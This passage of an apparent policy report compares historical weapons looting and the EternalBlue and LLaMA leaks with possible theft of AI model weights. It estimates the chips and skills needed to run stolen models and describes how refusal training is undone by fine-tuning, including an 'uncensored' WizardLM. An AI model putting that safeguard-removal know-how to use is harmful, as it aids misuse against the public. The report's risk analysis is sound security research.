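The weapons spread abroad when a war created demand for them. After fighting began in neighbouring Kosovo in 1998, smugglers bought looted rifles and took them north across the border, according to the BBC World Service's *Interview with an arms smuggler*. IWPR's *Armed to the Teeth* reports that the looting also suddenly increased the supply of guns in Macedonia, and that the Kosovo war increased it again. Some of these weapons stayed in the region because, as the Small Arms Survey (2005) notes, the international community chose not to fully disarm the Kosovo Liberation Army. An ethnic Albanian insurgency broke out in Macedonia in 2001. The looting made these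 conflicts cheaper to fight but didn't cause them, as they had their own political origins.

By 2005 Albania had collected about 223,000 of the guns, or 41% of the higher estimate, but only about 14% of the ammunition. IWPR's *Albania* reports that the United Nations spent a little over $3 million in exchange for weapons, and that criminal gangs probably held many of the guns still missing. One UN programme offered communities small development projects in return for guns. BICC, a research institute in Bonn that evaluated the programme, found that this avoided many of the problems of paying individuals. It also gave neighbours a shared reason to persuade one another to hand weapons in.

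### Iraq's explosives and its army

Before the war in Iraq, the Al Qaqaa complex south of Baghdad held about 195 tonnes of HMX, a powerful explosive that can be used to set off a nuclear weapon, in bunkers that the IAEA had sealed. The site also held 141 tonnes of RDX and about 6 tonnes of PETN, two other high explosives. According to the Acronym Institute, inspectors verified these stocks in January 2003, two months before the American-led invasion.

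The Iraqi government reported the loss to the IAEA on 10 October 2004. It blamed looting after 9 April 2003, the day Baghdad fell, in a letter that ElBaradei (2004), the agency's head, passed to the UN Security Council. The agency told the American-led coalition five days after the Iraqi report, according to UN News' *Over 340 tons of high explosives missing from Iraq* (2004). So about 18 months passed between the apparent loss and the first formal warning, even though inspectors had sealed and measured the most sensitive material.

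It is unclear what happened to the explosives. Albright and Hinderstein (2004) used satellite images to examine the dispute over their fate, which broke out a week before the American presidential election. Iraqi forces may have moved the explosives before American troops arrived. Nobody has publicly traced them to particular attacks.

Al Qaqaa was one of many looted sites. GAO's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2007) found that coalition forces couldn't adequately secure Iraq's conventional munitions sites and that widespread looting followed. Within months, insurgents were using looted shells and explosives in roadside bombs. Four years after the invasion, the US Defense Department's response still hadn't focused on securing such sites in future operations.

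The coalition made the problem worse by putting trained men out of work when weapons were easy to find. On 23 May 2003 the occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army, leaving several hundred thousand men without jobs. A month later, after protests, it announced monthly payments for many of them. Some former officers joined the insurgency, and several later held senior positions in Islamic State. The order probably wasn't the only reason, since many soldiers had already gone home and officers who belonged to the ruling Ba'ath party also faced a ban from public employment. The White House review also mentions reports that Iran had approached Iraqi weapons and missile scientists.

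### Libya and Afghanistan

Libya's weapons depots began to empty during the 2011 uprising against Muammar Gaddafi, and nobody had a full inventory. Gaddafi had bought about 20,000 shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles over several decades. By early 2012, American and Libyan teams had accounted for around 5,000 of them. Air strikes destroyed some of the others, and militias took an unknown number.

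Tuareg fighters who had served in Gaddafi's forces drove home to Mali with their weapons, and in January 2012, about three months after Gaddafi's death, a Tuareg movement began a rebellion there. By early April the rebels and allied jihadist groups had taken the main towns of northern Mali, helped by a coup in the capital. Mali had experienced Tuareg rebellions since the 1960s, so the weapons didn't create the conflict. But they arrived with experienced soldiers who had a cause and a place to fight, which is probably why the rebellion began so soon. By 2013 a UN panel of experts was tracking confirmed or suspected arms transfers from Libya to more than 12 countries.

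Libya's most dangerous stock, its remaining mustard gas, a chemical weapon, stayed under guard and did not spread in the same way. Libya finished destroying it in 2014 with foreign help. The Congressional Research Service cites Libya as an example of the Nunn-Lugar programmes' expansion to other countries in civil conflict.

The Afghan government collapsed in August 2021, and the Taliban took over its arsenal almost intact. The US Defense Department later estimated that equipment worth about $7 billion remained, including more than 300,000 weapons. It based these figures on records of what the United States had supplied, because nobody could count what was in the depots afterwards. UN monitors have reported that some of the weapons reached the Pakistani Taliban, a separate militant group whose attacks in Pakistan increased after 2021.

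The Taliban also captured personal data. American forces and the Afghan government had used handheld devices to scan fingerprints, faces and irises, and government databases listed soldiers and police officers. One personnel and pay system held about half a million records, including the names of relatives. By mid-2023 the UN mission in Afghanistan had recorded more than 200 extrajudicial killings of former officials and members of the security forces. It is unclear how often the Taliban used the captured data to find people, because it could also identify them through neighbours and paper files.

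### How well does the comparison with AI hold?

The theft of an AI model would be harder to detect than the theft of most of these weapons. When Smirnov stole uranium, his institute had less of it, even if its accounts weren't precise enough to show the loss. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a lab needs records of what left its machines. Removing everything from Al Qaqaa would have taken about 34 ten-tonne lorries, which satellites can photograph. A model's weights can be sent over the internet without anyone carrying them out.

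This also takes away several chances to stop the thief. Soviet thieves had to carry metal past guards, sometimes across borders, and find a customer. Someone who steals weights for money still needs a customer, and the police could pose as one. But after the arrest they would have to find every other copy, and a thief who isn't interested in money could just publish the file.

Weapon buybacks work because each rifle the authorities collect is one fewer in circulation. If the police deleted two of five stolen copies of an AI model, anyone with one of the other three could replace them within hours. A seller could also accept the payment and keep a copy. Unlike explosives, a model is not used up in an attack. Each copy needs computers to run, however, which limits how many people can use it at once.

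Stolen weapons stay dangerous for longer than stolen models would. Guns from Albania's Communist-era depots were still turning up more than two decades after the looting, and uranium stays usable for far longer than any government lasts. A stolen model loses most of its added danger once anyone can download an equally capable one. If that took a year, and the missing item at Sukhumi had been a model copied in 1992, it would have added little risk by the time inspectors returned in 1997. But it would have been most dangerous in the first year, when nobody could get in to check.

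Of these five cases, the scientists' knowledge and the Afghan records are most like model weights. A scientist who teaches a foreign team still has the knowledge, and a database can be copied like any other file. Unlike weights, however, knowledge spreads slowly because people have to learn it, and fingerprints don't become obsolete. Leaked hacking tools are a closer match in both respects, because they are software that people can copy and run, and they do become obsolete.

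Some lessons still apply despite these differences, and the most important is that much depends on the people with access. The guards with garden rakes protected their uranium when the state couldn't, while Smirnov used his job to steal. An AI lab's engineers could also protect or steal what they have access to, so it matters whether anyone is still paying them. Iraq's experience suggests that the money should arrive before staff lose their jobs, and a lab may have less time to arrange this than the occupying army did.

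Institutions also tend to protect their most dangerous possessions and neglect the rest. Soviet warheads and Libyan mustard gas stayed under guard while ordinary arms depots were emptied. A failing lab might secure its flagship model but forget a backup, or an unreleased version that only a few researchers used. If the forgotten model were still more capable than public ones, someone could take a dangerous system with nobody there to notice, as happened with the uranium at Sukhumi.

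Harm followed soonest when the recipients already had a purpose and the means to act on it. Albanian rifles became valuable in Kosovo once there was a war to fight, and the Tuareg fighters brought their own military experience to Mali. But a Soviet technician with a jar of uranium usually knew nobody who could use it. For an AI model, the equivalent recipient is a group that already has chips, skilled staff and a target. Distance, which gave some protection against rifles, would give almost none against such a group, because a model is a file that can be sent anywhere in the world.

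Outside help was slow in every case where it mattered. The science centres funded their first project more than two years after the Soviet collapse, and the IAEA did not hear about Al Qaqaa for about 18 months. The delay was survivable in the Soviet case because the weapons were heavy, the thieves were mostly amateurs and the soldiers stayed at their posts. Copying an AI model takes hours, so any outside help would have to be ready before the lab failed.

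## What followed when hacking tools and model weights leaked?

Powerful software has leaked in at least two well-documented cases. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and other attackers soon used them in two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record. In 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model on a public file-sharing network, and no known disaster followed. These cases are better evidence of what people do with leaked copies than of how institutional failure leads to a leak, because neither organisation had collapsed.

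### How the NSA lost EternalBlue

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, usually to run an attacker's commands on someone else's computer. The NSA's EternalBlue exploited a flaw in Server Message Block (SMB), the part of Windows that shares files and printers over a network. An attacker could use it without a password, and the victim didn't have to click on anything.

The NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw, according to Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a syndicated Washington Post story. A former employee compared using it to "fishing with dynamite". In the early years, the tool often crashed target computers, so NSA hackers needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target. Some officials asked whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report.

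The Shadow Brokers published their first files on 13 August 2016, according to the blog post *NSA-Linked Group Hacked?* (2016). *Equation*, an analysis by the security company Symantec, counted about 4,000 files, most of them several years old. They were mainly for breaking into firewalls and routers. The group said it would auction its best files and asked for a million bitcoin, then worth about $576 million. Ten days after the release, it had received $1,023. The auction may never have been serious. If it was, the Shadow Brokers had the same trouble finding a buyer as the Soviet uranium thieves, though unlike the thieves, they could publish what they had.

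It is still unclear how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. Former officials told the Washington Post that the tools were identical to ones taken by Harold Martin, an NSA contractor accused of stealing almost all of the agency's collection. Prosecutors charged him with stealing government property and keeping classified information, not with giving it to the Shadow Brokers.

After the NSA learned of the theft, it eventually warned Microsoft, which released a security update on 14 March 2017. Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017) describes the update. A month later, the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue with a large set of other Windows tools. Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) lists twelve of the exploits. Updates had already fixed the flaws behind nine of them, and the other three didn't work on versions of Windows that Microsoft still supported.

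| Date | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 13 August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers publish their first files | |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases the patch | 213 |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry spreads | 28 |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya spreads | 46 |

### From publication to WannaCry

Attackers were using the tools within days of the release. CyberScoop's *That was fast* reports that a scan on 18 April, four days after the release, found 35,000 computers infected with DoublePulsar, an NSA backdoor that lets an attacker install more software later. Tutorials had been circulating on hacking forums since the day of the release, and experts thought amateurs were probably responsible for most of the infections. Check Point Research (2017) reports that more than 400,000 computers were infected before WannaCry. The two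 counts may come from different methods, so the difference between them isn't a reliable measure of growth.

By 2 May, and possibly by 24 April, criminals were also using EternalBlue to make money. Proofpoint's *Adylkuzz Cryptocurrency Mining Malware Spreading for Weeks Via EternalBlue/DoublePulsar* describes Adylkuzz, malware that used victims' computers to generate the cryptocurrency Monero. When Proofpoint's researchers connected a vulnerable computer to the internet, Adylkuzz infected it within 20 minutes. Three of the criminals' payment addresses had received about $43,000 in total. Adylkuzz also blocked SMB connections on each computer it infected, which kept out competing malware and may have slowed WannaCry.

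WannaCry was ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. Its creators combined EternalBlue with code that searched for other vulnerable computers, so it spread on its own. *Investigation* (2017), by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, says WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. BBC News' *NHS 'could have prevented' WannaCry ransomware attack* puts the number of countries at more than 150. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for the attack.

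WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for England's National Health Service (NHS), although the NHS wasn't a specific target. It locked staff out of their devices at 34 of these trusts. The other 46 had no reported infections but were still disrupted, in some cases because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. WannaCry also infected 595 general practices. The NHS identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at 19,494. Five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere.

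WannaCry could have done more damage. Before it locked a computer, it tried to contact a particular web address, and it stopped if it got a response. A security researcher registered the address on the first evening, which worked as a kill switch. Some NHS organisations were already infected but never lost access to their computers. The attackers could have left out the web address check, so the outbreak's early end owed a lot to luck.

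### Why the patch didn't prevent the damage

Microsoft had released its patch 59 days before WannaCry struck, but the patch protected only computers that had it installed. NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national IT systems, had sent critical alerts in March and April. It couldn't force trusts to act on them, and the health department had no formal way to check which trusts had. None of the 88 trusts that NHS Digital inspected before the attack had passed.

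Old computers were only a small part of the problem. The National Audit Office found that most infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so their owners could have installed the patch. Properly managed firewalls between NHS networks and the internet would also have protected even unpatched machines from infection.

Installing an update across a hospital can interrupt services or stop older equipment from working. In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepts that updates can be a serious practical challenge, but says customers can't protect themselves without them. He also criticises governments for keeping flaws secret, and compares the loss of the NSA's exploits to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. The flaw was in Microsoft's own product, so the company had an interest in sharing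 the blame, but the NSA's years of silence did leave Microsoft's customers exposed.

Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, thought the NSA had been right to warn Microsoft but that a senior official should also have told the public how urgent the patch was. Such a warning would have had a drawback, because attackers can compare a program before and after an update to find the flaw. But until 14 April, when a finished exploit became available to download, they would have had to write one themselves, which takes time and skill.

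NotPetya caused enormous damage on 27 June, 105 days after the patch and more than six weeks after WannaCry had made the danger widely known. The attackers hid it in an update for M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used. It spread inside company networks using two leaked NSA exploits, EternalBlue and EternalRomance, and passwords it found on infected computers. If one of those passwords belonged to an administrator, NotPetya could also spread to computers that had the patch. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims had no realistic way to recover their files even if they paid.

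An early estimate put NotPetya's cost to companies at more than $1.2 billion. Tom Bossert, the White House's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, later put it at about $10 billion. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that the shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million, and that the security firm ESET estimated that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. That share probably describes infections better than financial losses, because several of the largest known losses were at multinational companies based elsewhere. The concentration in Ukraine fits the way the attack began, with software that mostly Ukrainian firms and their foreign partners used. It also fits the motive the American government gave in February 2018, when it and Britain blamed the Russian military. DW quotes the White House as calling the attack part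 of an effort to destabilise Ukraine.

The leaked exploits made NotPetya more destructive, but nobody can say by how much, because it could also spread with stolen passwords. Microsoft's patch probably prevented a lot of harm in both attacks. Some critics of the NSA pointed out that Microsoft would have had no fix ready if the Shadow Brokers had published EternalBlue in 2014. Microsoft had a month's head start because the NSA was still operating, knew what it had lost and warned the company. If an AI lab collapsed, there might be nobody left to give such a warning.

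### An earlier, quieter user

Another group, which Symantec calls Buckeye, was using related tools before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec's *Buckeye* traces the group's earliest known attack to 31 March 2016, 135 days before the first release and more than a year before EternalBlue's. The group attacked a target in Hong Kong with a version of DoublePulsar, and an educational institution in Belgium an hour later. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) connects the group to China.

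Buckeye's version differed from the leaked one and seemed newer, so it probably came from somewhere else. To install it, Buckeye used its own exploit tool, which relied on two Windows flaws that Microsoft didn't yet know about. Microsoft fixed one in March 2017 and the other in March 2019, six months after Symantec reported it.

Symantec's researchers don't know how Buckeye got the NSA's code. They think the group may have recorded network traffic during an NSA attack and rebuilt the tools from it. They found less support for the group having broken into a poorly protected NSA server or had help from an insider. Buckeye never used FuzzBunch, the leaked program for managing the NSA's tools, which suggests that it had only a few of them. If Buckeye did rebuild them from recorded traffic, the NSA lost exclusive control of the tools by using them, much as a lab can lose exclusive control of some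 of a model's abilities through distillation.

Buckeye seems to have wanted information, so it had good reason to avoid attention. Symantec published its findings in May 2019, more than three years after the first known attack. A theft of model weights might stay hidden for just as long. Buckeye's known activity stopped in mid-2017, and American prosecutors indicted three alleged members that November, but the danger continued because someone kept using the exploit tool until at least September 2018.

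### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights to researchers case by case, under a licence that banned commercial use. A week later, on 3 March, someone posted a torrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. People who download a torrent share pieces of the file with one another, so Meta couldn't stop the copying by shutting down one server. It asked some websites to remove copies, but by then many people had their own. At two bytes per parameter, the largest version took up about 130 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary laptop's drive.

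The model soon became easy to run, too. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software that could run LLaMA on an ordinary computer. The smallest version of LLaMA needed only about 3.5 gigabytes when each parameter was stored in half a byte.

Meta had trained the original LLaMA to continue text, but not to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. People who wanted a useful chatbot therefore had to train it further, which turned out to be cheap. On 13 March, researchers at Stanford released Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA that they had trained on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, for less than $600. Vicuna, a stronger chatbot trained on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, followed on 30 March. University researchers could get LLaMA from Meta legitimately, so these projects are evidence of how easily others could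 adapt the weights, but they don't prove that the projects depended on the leak.

Removing safeguards was also easy. In May 2023 the programmer Eric Hartford published an "uncensored" version of WizardLM, another chatbot based on LLaMA. He deleted the refusals from WizardLM's training examples and trained LLaMA on the rest.

The best-known military use of Meta's models came later and probably didn't involve the leaked weights. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), Dawn's copy of a November 2024 Reuters story, describes a Chinese research paper from that June. Six researchers had used Llama to build ChatBIT, a chatbot with potential military applications that was meant to help with gathering intelligence and making operational decisions. They came from three institutions, two of them under the Chinese army's main research academy. The paper didn't establish whether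 the army had ever used ChatBIT.

Reports differ on which model the researchers started with. Ghanaian Times' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, another copy of the Reuters story, names the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* calls it "Llama-13B", which could also mean the leaked model. The Reuters wording is more specific and closer to the original reporting. If it is accurate, the researchers used a model that Meta had deliberately published in July 2023, so ChatBIT is evidence about open release.

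Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the ban had no practical effect on a Chinese military institute that already had the weights. RSIS (2025), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that the US Defense Department had also explored similar military uses with American companies, and that Meta changed its policy in November 2024 to let US government agencies use its models.

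No investigator seems to have publicly traced a serious attack or other major harm to the leaked LLaMA weights. People may well have used them for spam, fraud or harassment without anyone finding out, because a message written by LLaMA looks much like one written by another model or a person. Criminals could also use openly released models. WormGPT, a chatbot advertised to them in mid-2023, was reportedly based on GPT-J, whose developers had published its weights two years earlier.

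The LLaMA leak is now mostly of historical interest. The original weights appeared on 4chan 137 days before Meta itself published Llama 2, and far stronger models have followed. Mistral Large 4, for example, has about 16 times as many parameters as the largest LLaMA.

### Comparing the two leaks

The EternalBlue leak led to disaster within a month and the LLaMA leak didn't, probably mainly because EternalBlue was close to a finished weapon. It broke into computers predictably, and a novice with a tutorial could use it. LLaMA was a general tool that wrote text, often badly, and someone who wanted to cause harm with it still needed a plan and most of the skill to carry it out.

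The difference in speed is easy to exaggerate. People began adapting LLaMA within days, almost as quickly as hackers started using the NSA's tools. Something with an obvious military purpose took much longer to appear. The ChatBIT paper came out about 15 months after the LLaMA leak, or 11 months after the release of Llama 2, but that delay may reflect when researchers chose to publish more than how long the work took.

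Harm from EternalBlue was also easier to identify than harm from LLaMA. Security researchers connected WannaCry and NotPetya to the EternalBlue leak almost immediately because both contained code they could recognise, although governments took months to blame particular states. LLaMA's output had no comparable identifying feature. The lack of known harm from the LLaMA leak is therefore fairly good evidence that it didn't cause a catastrophe, but poor evidence that it didn't lead to smaller crimes.

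A stolen copy of Mythos Preview would combine features of both kinds of leak, since it is a general model that can also write exploits. The harm might start more slowly than it did after EternalBlue leaked, because the thief would first have to get the model running, but it would be harder to stop with patches. The NSA knew which flaw EternalBlue exploited, so it could tell Microsoft what to fix. A lab that lost a model like Mythos Preview could report the flaws the model had already found, but not the ones a thief might use it to find next.

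## What would it take to use a model obtained this way?

A copy of a model's weights does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable chips. The smallest LLaMA ran on an ordinary computer, but the largest models today need a specialised server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The recipient also needs engineers to get the model working and a way to get past its refusals. Someone with a stolen account avoids most of this, because the lab is still running the model. Even with a working model, causing many of the worst harms also takes materials, equipment and practical skill.

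### Chips and their cost

Large models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. To produce answers at a useful speed, the chips need to keep the whole model in their own fast memory. The example model uses only 49 billion of its 1.05 trillion parameters for each token, but the memory has to hold all of them, according to Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs.

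Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes. At one byte per parameter, the example model takes up 1,050 gigabytes, so it just fits. The remaining 78 gigabytes hold the working memory for every conversation, which limits how many long tasks the model can handle at once. According to news.at, every example in the documentation for Mistral Large 4 uses eight GPUs. Mistral also recommends a server of eight H200s for the model's predecessor, Large 3. That model is about a third smaller, so it leaves much more room.

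At half a byte per parameter, the example model would take up 525 gigabytes and fit on four H200s, which have 564 gigabytes of memory between them. The real compressed version of Large 4 is about 610 gigabytes, so it would need a fifth H200, or four of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have 192 gigabytes each. Compression also has drawbacks. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a guide to running Large 4's predecessor with free software, recommends that model's compressed version mainly for tasks that involve fewer than 64,000 tokens at a time.

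Rental prices for these chips differ widely between suppliers and change quickly. At an assumed price of $2 to $10 an hour for each H200, a server of eight would cost $384 to $1,920 a day. Buying is much more expensive. Zhang puts the price of an H100, an older chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, at about $40,000. The example model would need at least 14, which would cost about $560,000 before servers and electricity.

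Few terrorist groups have spent that much on an attack. Zhang puts the cost of the September 11 attacks at about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and cites Oftedal's study of forty plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. But $50,000 would rent the eight-chip server for 26 to 130 days. The supplier could refuse a suspicious customer or switch off the server, although it may not know what the customer is running.

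### One user or thousands of agents

One person using the example model needs the whole server for its memory but leaves nearly all of its computing power idle. The model performs about 98 billion operations for each token, one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter. Nvidia rates the H200 at roughly 2 quadrillion operations a second at this precision. A user who received 10 tokens a second, faster than most people read, would use about 0.006% of the rated speed of eight chips.

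Mistral's shared service charges $0.70 per million tokens of input to Large 4 and $2.10 per million tokens of output. Someone who asked 200 questions a day, with 1,000 tokens in each question and each answer, would pay 56 cents a day. A thief with a private server would pay hundreds of dollars a day for the same answers, because no other customers share the cost. Spheron calculates that running one of Mistral's open models privately becomes cheaper than paying for the service only above about 350 million tokens a day, more than a single cluster can process. An attacker would therefore pay for a private server only to get secrecy, freedom from safeguards or a model that isn't available elsewhere.

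Running 10,000 agents at once would take a small data centre. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, for instance by writing code, running it and correcting the errors. If each agent produced 50 tokens a second, together they would need 49 quadrillion operations a second. About 25 H200s could do this at their rated speed, but chips that generate text reach only a fraction of that speed because they spend much of their time moving data. At a tenth of the rated speed, the agents would need about 245 chips in 31 servers, which would cost roughly $12,000 to $60,000 a day and draw around 300 kilowatts of electricity. Processing the material the agents had to read would take additional computing power.

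Computing power also affects what a model can achieve. Zhang cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which models succeeded at more hacking tasks when they could use more tokens. A gang with one server could therefore have the same weights as a lab and still get worse results. Limited computing power matters less to someone who wants advice. A person who spent months on a weapon might need only a few thousand answers, which one server could produce in a day.

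### Engineers and software

A published model is fairly easy to start because its developer wants people to use it. The vLLM guide gives a ready-made command for Large 3, and a competent programmer with the right server could probably have it running within a day.

A stolen closed model might come without any of this. The thief has to know the model's architecture to combine the weights correctly. The lab's software may depend on its internal systems or on chips the thief doesn't have. Anthropic, for example, uses chips designed by Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's. A skilled team could probably rebuild what was missing, but it might take weeks or months. It would take much less time if the thief had also copied the lab's code or hired one of its engineers, both of which are more likely when a lab is collapsing.

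To act as an agent, the model also needs tools, such as software that lets it run programs, search the web and keep notes. Free versions exist, and adapting one is much easier than running the model.

A stolen model may become more useful later, as new techniques are developed. In early 2025, researchers found that about 1,000 worked examples could teach an existing model to reason at length before answering, which made it much better at mathematics. Anyone who had kept an older model could then try the same thing. But new techniques also improve open-weight models, so they don't necessarily give the thief a lasting advantage.

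### Removing the safeguards

A copied model's refusal training is fairly easy to undo. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which a small number of harmful examples undid this training. Retraining a model for an innocent purpose can also weaken its refusals. One of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese developer Z.AI, publishes the weights of its own models, so it has little reason to exaggerate how easily safeguards can be removed.

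One way researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove is unlearning, which aims to delete dangerous knowledge from a model instead of teaching the model not to share it. Tse and colleagues report that these methods have tended to hide the knowledge rather than delete it, and that retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken some of the best methods.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better. Models trained this way resist later tampering far more strongly and do no worse on unrelated tasks. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), also describes this filtering as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. Filtering is probably also less useful against hacking, which draws on much the same knowledge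 as ordinary programming, and a lab can't apply it to a model it has already trained.

The cost depends on what the attacker wants. Removing refusals from a model that already has a dangerous ability can take little training, and the programmer who "uncensored" WizardLM in 2023 did it without a lab's resources. Making the model better at harmful tasks is more expensive. Zhang places large-scale retraining for this purpose in a rough cost category of $1 million to $10 million. It is expensive partly because it needs so much memory. By a common rule of thumb, retraining all of a model's weights takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so the example model would need nearly 17 terabytes, or the memory of about 120 H200s. Methods that change only a small part of the model need far fewer.

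A thief who copied one of a lab's internal "helpful-only" versions might not have any safeguards to remove. If a model does have safeguards, one person could remove them and share the result, and others would not have to repeat the work. Tse and colleagues warn that a professional team could publish a model with its safeguards removed for ordinary users to download and run.

### What different actors could manage

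| Requirement | Individual | Criminal group | Company | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Could rent a server for a few days | Could rent a server for months | Could rent or buy many servers | May have its own data centres |
| Engineers | Could run a published model with some skill, but probably not a stolen closed one | Could hire a few | Has them or can hire them | Can recruit them or order them to help |
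| Safeguards | Would probably need a copy that someone else had stripped | Could probably remove refusals | Could also afford extensive retraining | Could also afford extensive retraining |
| Means of harm besides AI | A computer, but rarely a laboratory | Hacking tools and ways to launder money | Specialists, and laboratories in some industries | Laboratories, spies and armed forces |
| Likely main obstacle | Money and skill | Specialist knowledge | The law, and employees who might report it | Fear of retaliation |

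Zhang describes two imaginary attackers with unequal resources. One is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, with access to a university laboratory and less than $1,000 to spend. At the assumed rental prices, that budget would rent the eight-chip server for between half a day and two and a half days. The researcher already understands the science, so a model would be most useful for planning over several months, and a cheap account or a smaller open model would suit that better than a large stolen one.

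Zhang's other attacker is a gang of five with $50,000 to $1 million. Its members are good with AI but know little about their targets, and they want to be paid within days. They could afford the server for at least 26 days, but if getting a stolen model to work took weeks, they would probably choose a model that was ready to use.

Tse and colleagues conclude that the danger from the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and retraining them takes so much computing power and expertise. This seems right for retraining a model or running thousands of agents, but it is less convincing for a small group that wants private answers and can rent one server. The conclusion would not hold at all if somebody offered a model stripped of its safeguards as a service, since customers would then need only a way to pay.

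### What Aum Shinrikyo lacked

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, is the best-known example of a group that had money, scientists and laboratories but still failed with biological weapons. In the early 1990s it had thousands of followers, and common estimates put its wealth in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Seiichi Endo, who had done graduate work in virology at Kyoto University, led its biological programme.

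In 1990 members drove around the Tokyo area spraying what they believed was botulinum toxin, a powerful bacterial poison. In the summer of 1993 they spent several days releasing anthrax bacteria from the roof of their building in the city's Kameido district. Neighbours complained about the smell, but no one is confirmed to have fallen ill from either effort. Genetic analysis published in 2001 matched the Kameido bacteria to a strain used in animal vaccines, which is practically harmless to people. It isn't clear whether Endo knew this.

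The movement had more success with chemical weapons. It killed eight people with the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, and at least 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, when thousands more needed treatment. These attacks still fell far short of its plans. Zhang estimates that the sarin programme cost about $69 million in 2026 dollars, but the factory that was supposed to make sarin by the tonne never worked properly, and members prepared the sarin for the subway attack in a hurry.

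Part of the explanation is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire through practice and can't easily write down. Zhang uses the sociologist Harry Collins's classification, which has three kinds. The first could be put into words, but nobody has done so. The second is physical, like a technician's feel for a delicate procedure. The third belongs to a group whose members have learned to work together. Endo had a scientific education but had never worked in a weapons programme, so he would have lacked much of this knowledge. The movement also worked in secret and valued loyalty to its leader, which made it harder to get honest criticism or outside help.

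The anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001 killed five people at very little cost. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had spent years working with anthrax at a US Army laboratory, although a National Academy of Sciences review found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove it. If the FBI was right, one person with experience and access carried out a deadly anthrax attack, which Aum had failed to do despite its money.

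### How much of the gap could AI fill?

A model could probably supply some of what Aum lacked. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) notes that models now beat PhD-level experts on some tests of biological and chemical knowledge relevant to misuse. An adviser with that much knowledge might have noticed that the Kameido strain was harmless. It could also have answered questions that Endo couldn't safely ask another scientist, so secrecy would have hindered the movement less.

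Models can also provide some of the tacit knowledge that nobody has written down in one place, such as the likely reasons an experiment failed. They can't give anyone manual skill, although better advice should mean fewer failed attempts while the person learns. They also don't provide the materials, the equipment or a leader willing to hear bad news.

How much help users need therefore depends on what they already have. Zhang argues that an expert needs only a little help from AI, while a novice may depend on it for tasks that experts find routine. In biology, a model may make the most difference to people like Endo, who have scientific training and a laboratory but lack specific knowledge. A beginner would get more help from the model but still have more left to do. But beginners far outnumber trained microbiologists, so even a small chance of success for each of them could matter.

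Aum's failure is much weaker evidence about hacking. An agent can write an attack, run it, read the error message and try again without a laboratory or a person to do physical work. It practices on the same computers it uses to attack, so a hacker with a working copy of a strong model no longer faces much of the obstacle that stopped Endo.

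## What harm could follow?

Someone with a working copy of a powerful model might use it to break into computers, develop biological or chemical weapons, or manipulate and defraud people. Evidence about these harms comes from capability tests, controlled trials and observed misuse.

In a capability test, researchers give a model a task, such as taking over a simulated network, and record whether it succeeds. They often switch off its safeguards, so the result is close to what someone holding the weights could get the model to do. But the test doesn't measure whether a real attacker could use that ability. A controlled trial gives some people a model and others only the internet, then compares how well they do. This is the best way to measure what the model adds, but trials take so long that newer models have usually come out by the time the results are ready. Observed misuse proves that real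 people have caused harm with AI, but it covers only the cases that someone noticed, and investigators often can't tell how much the AI contributed.

### Tests of hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks for models to attack. In one of them, The Last Ones, the model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks, which each test a single hacking skill. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

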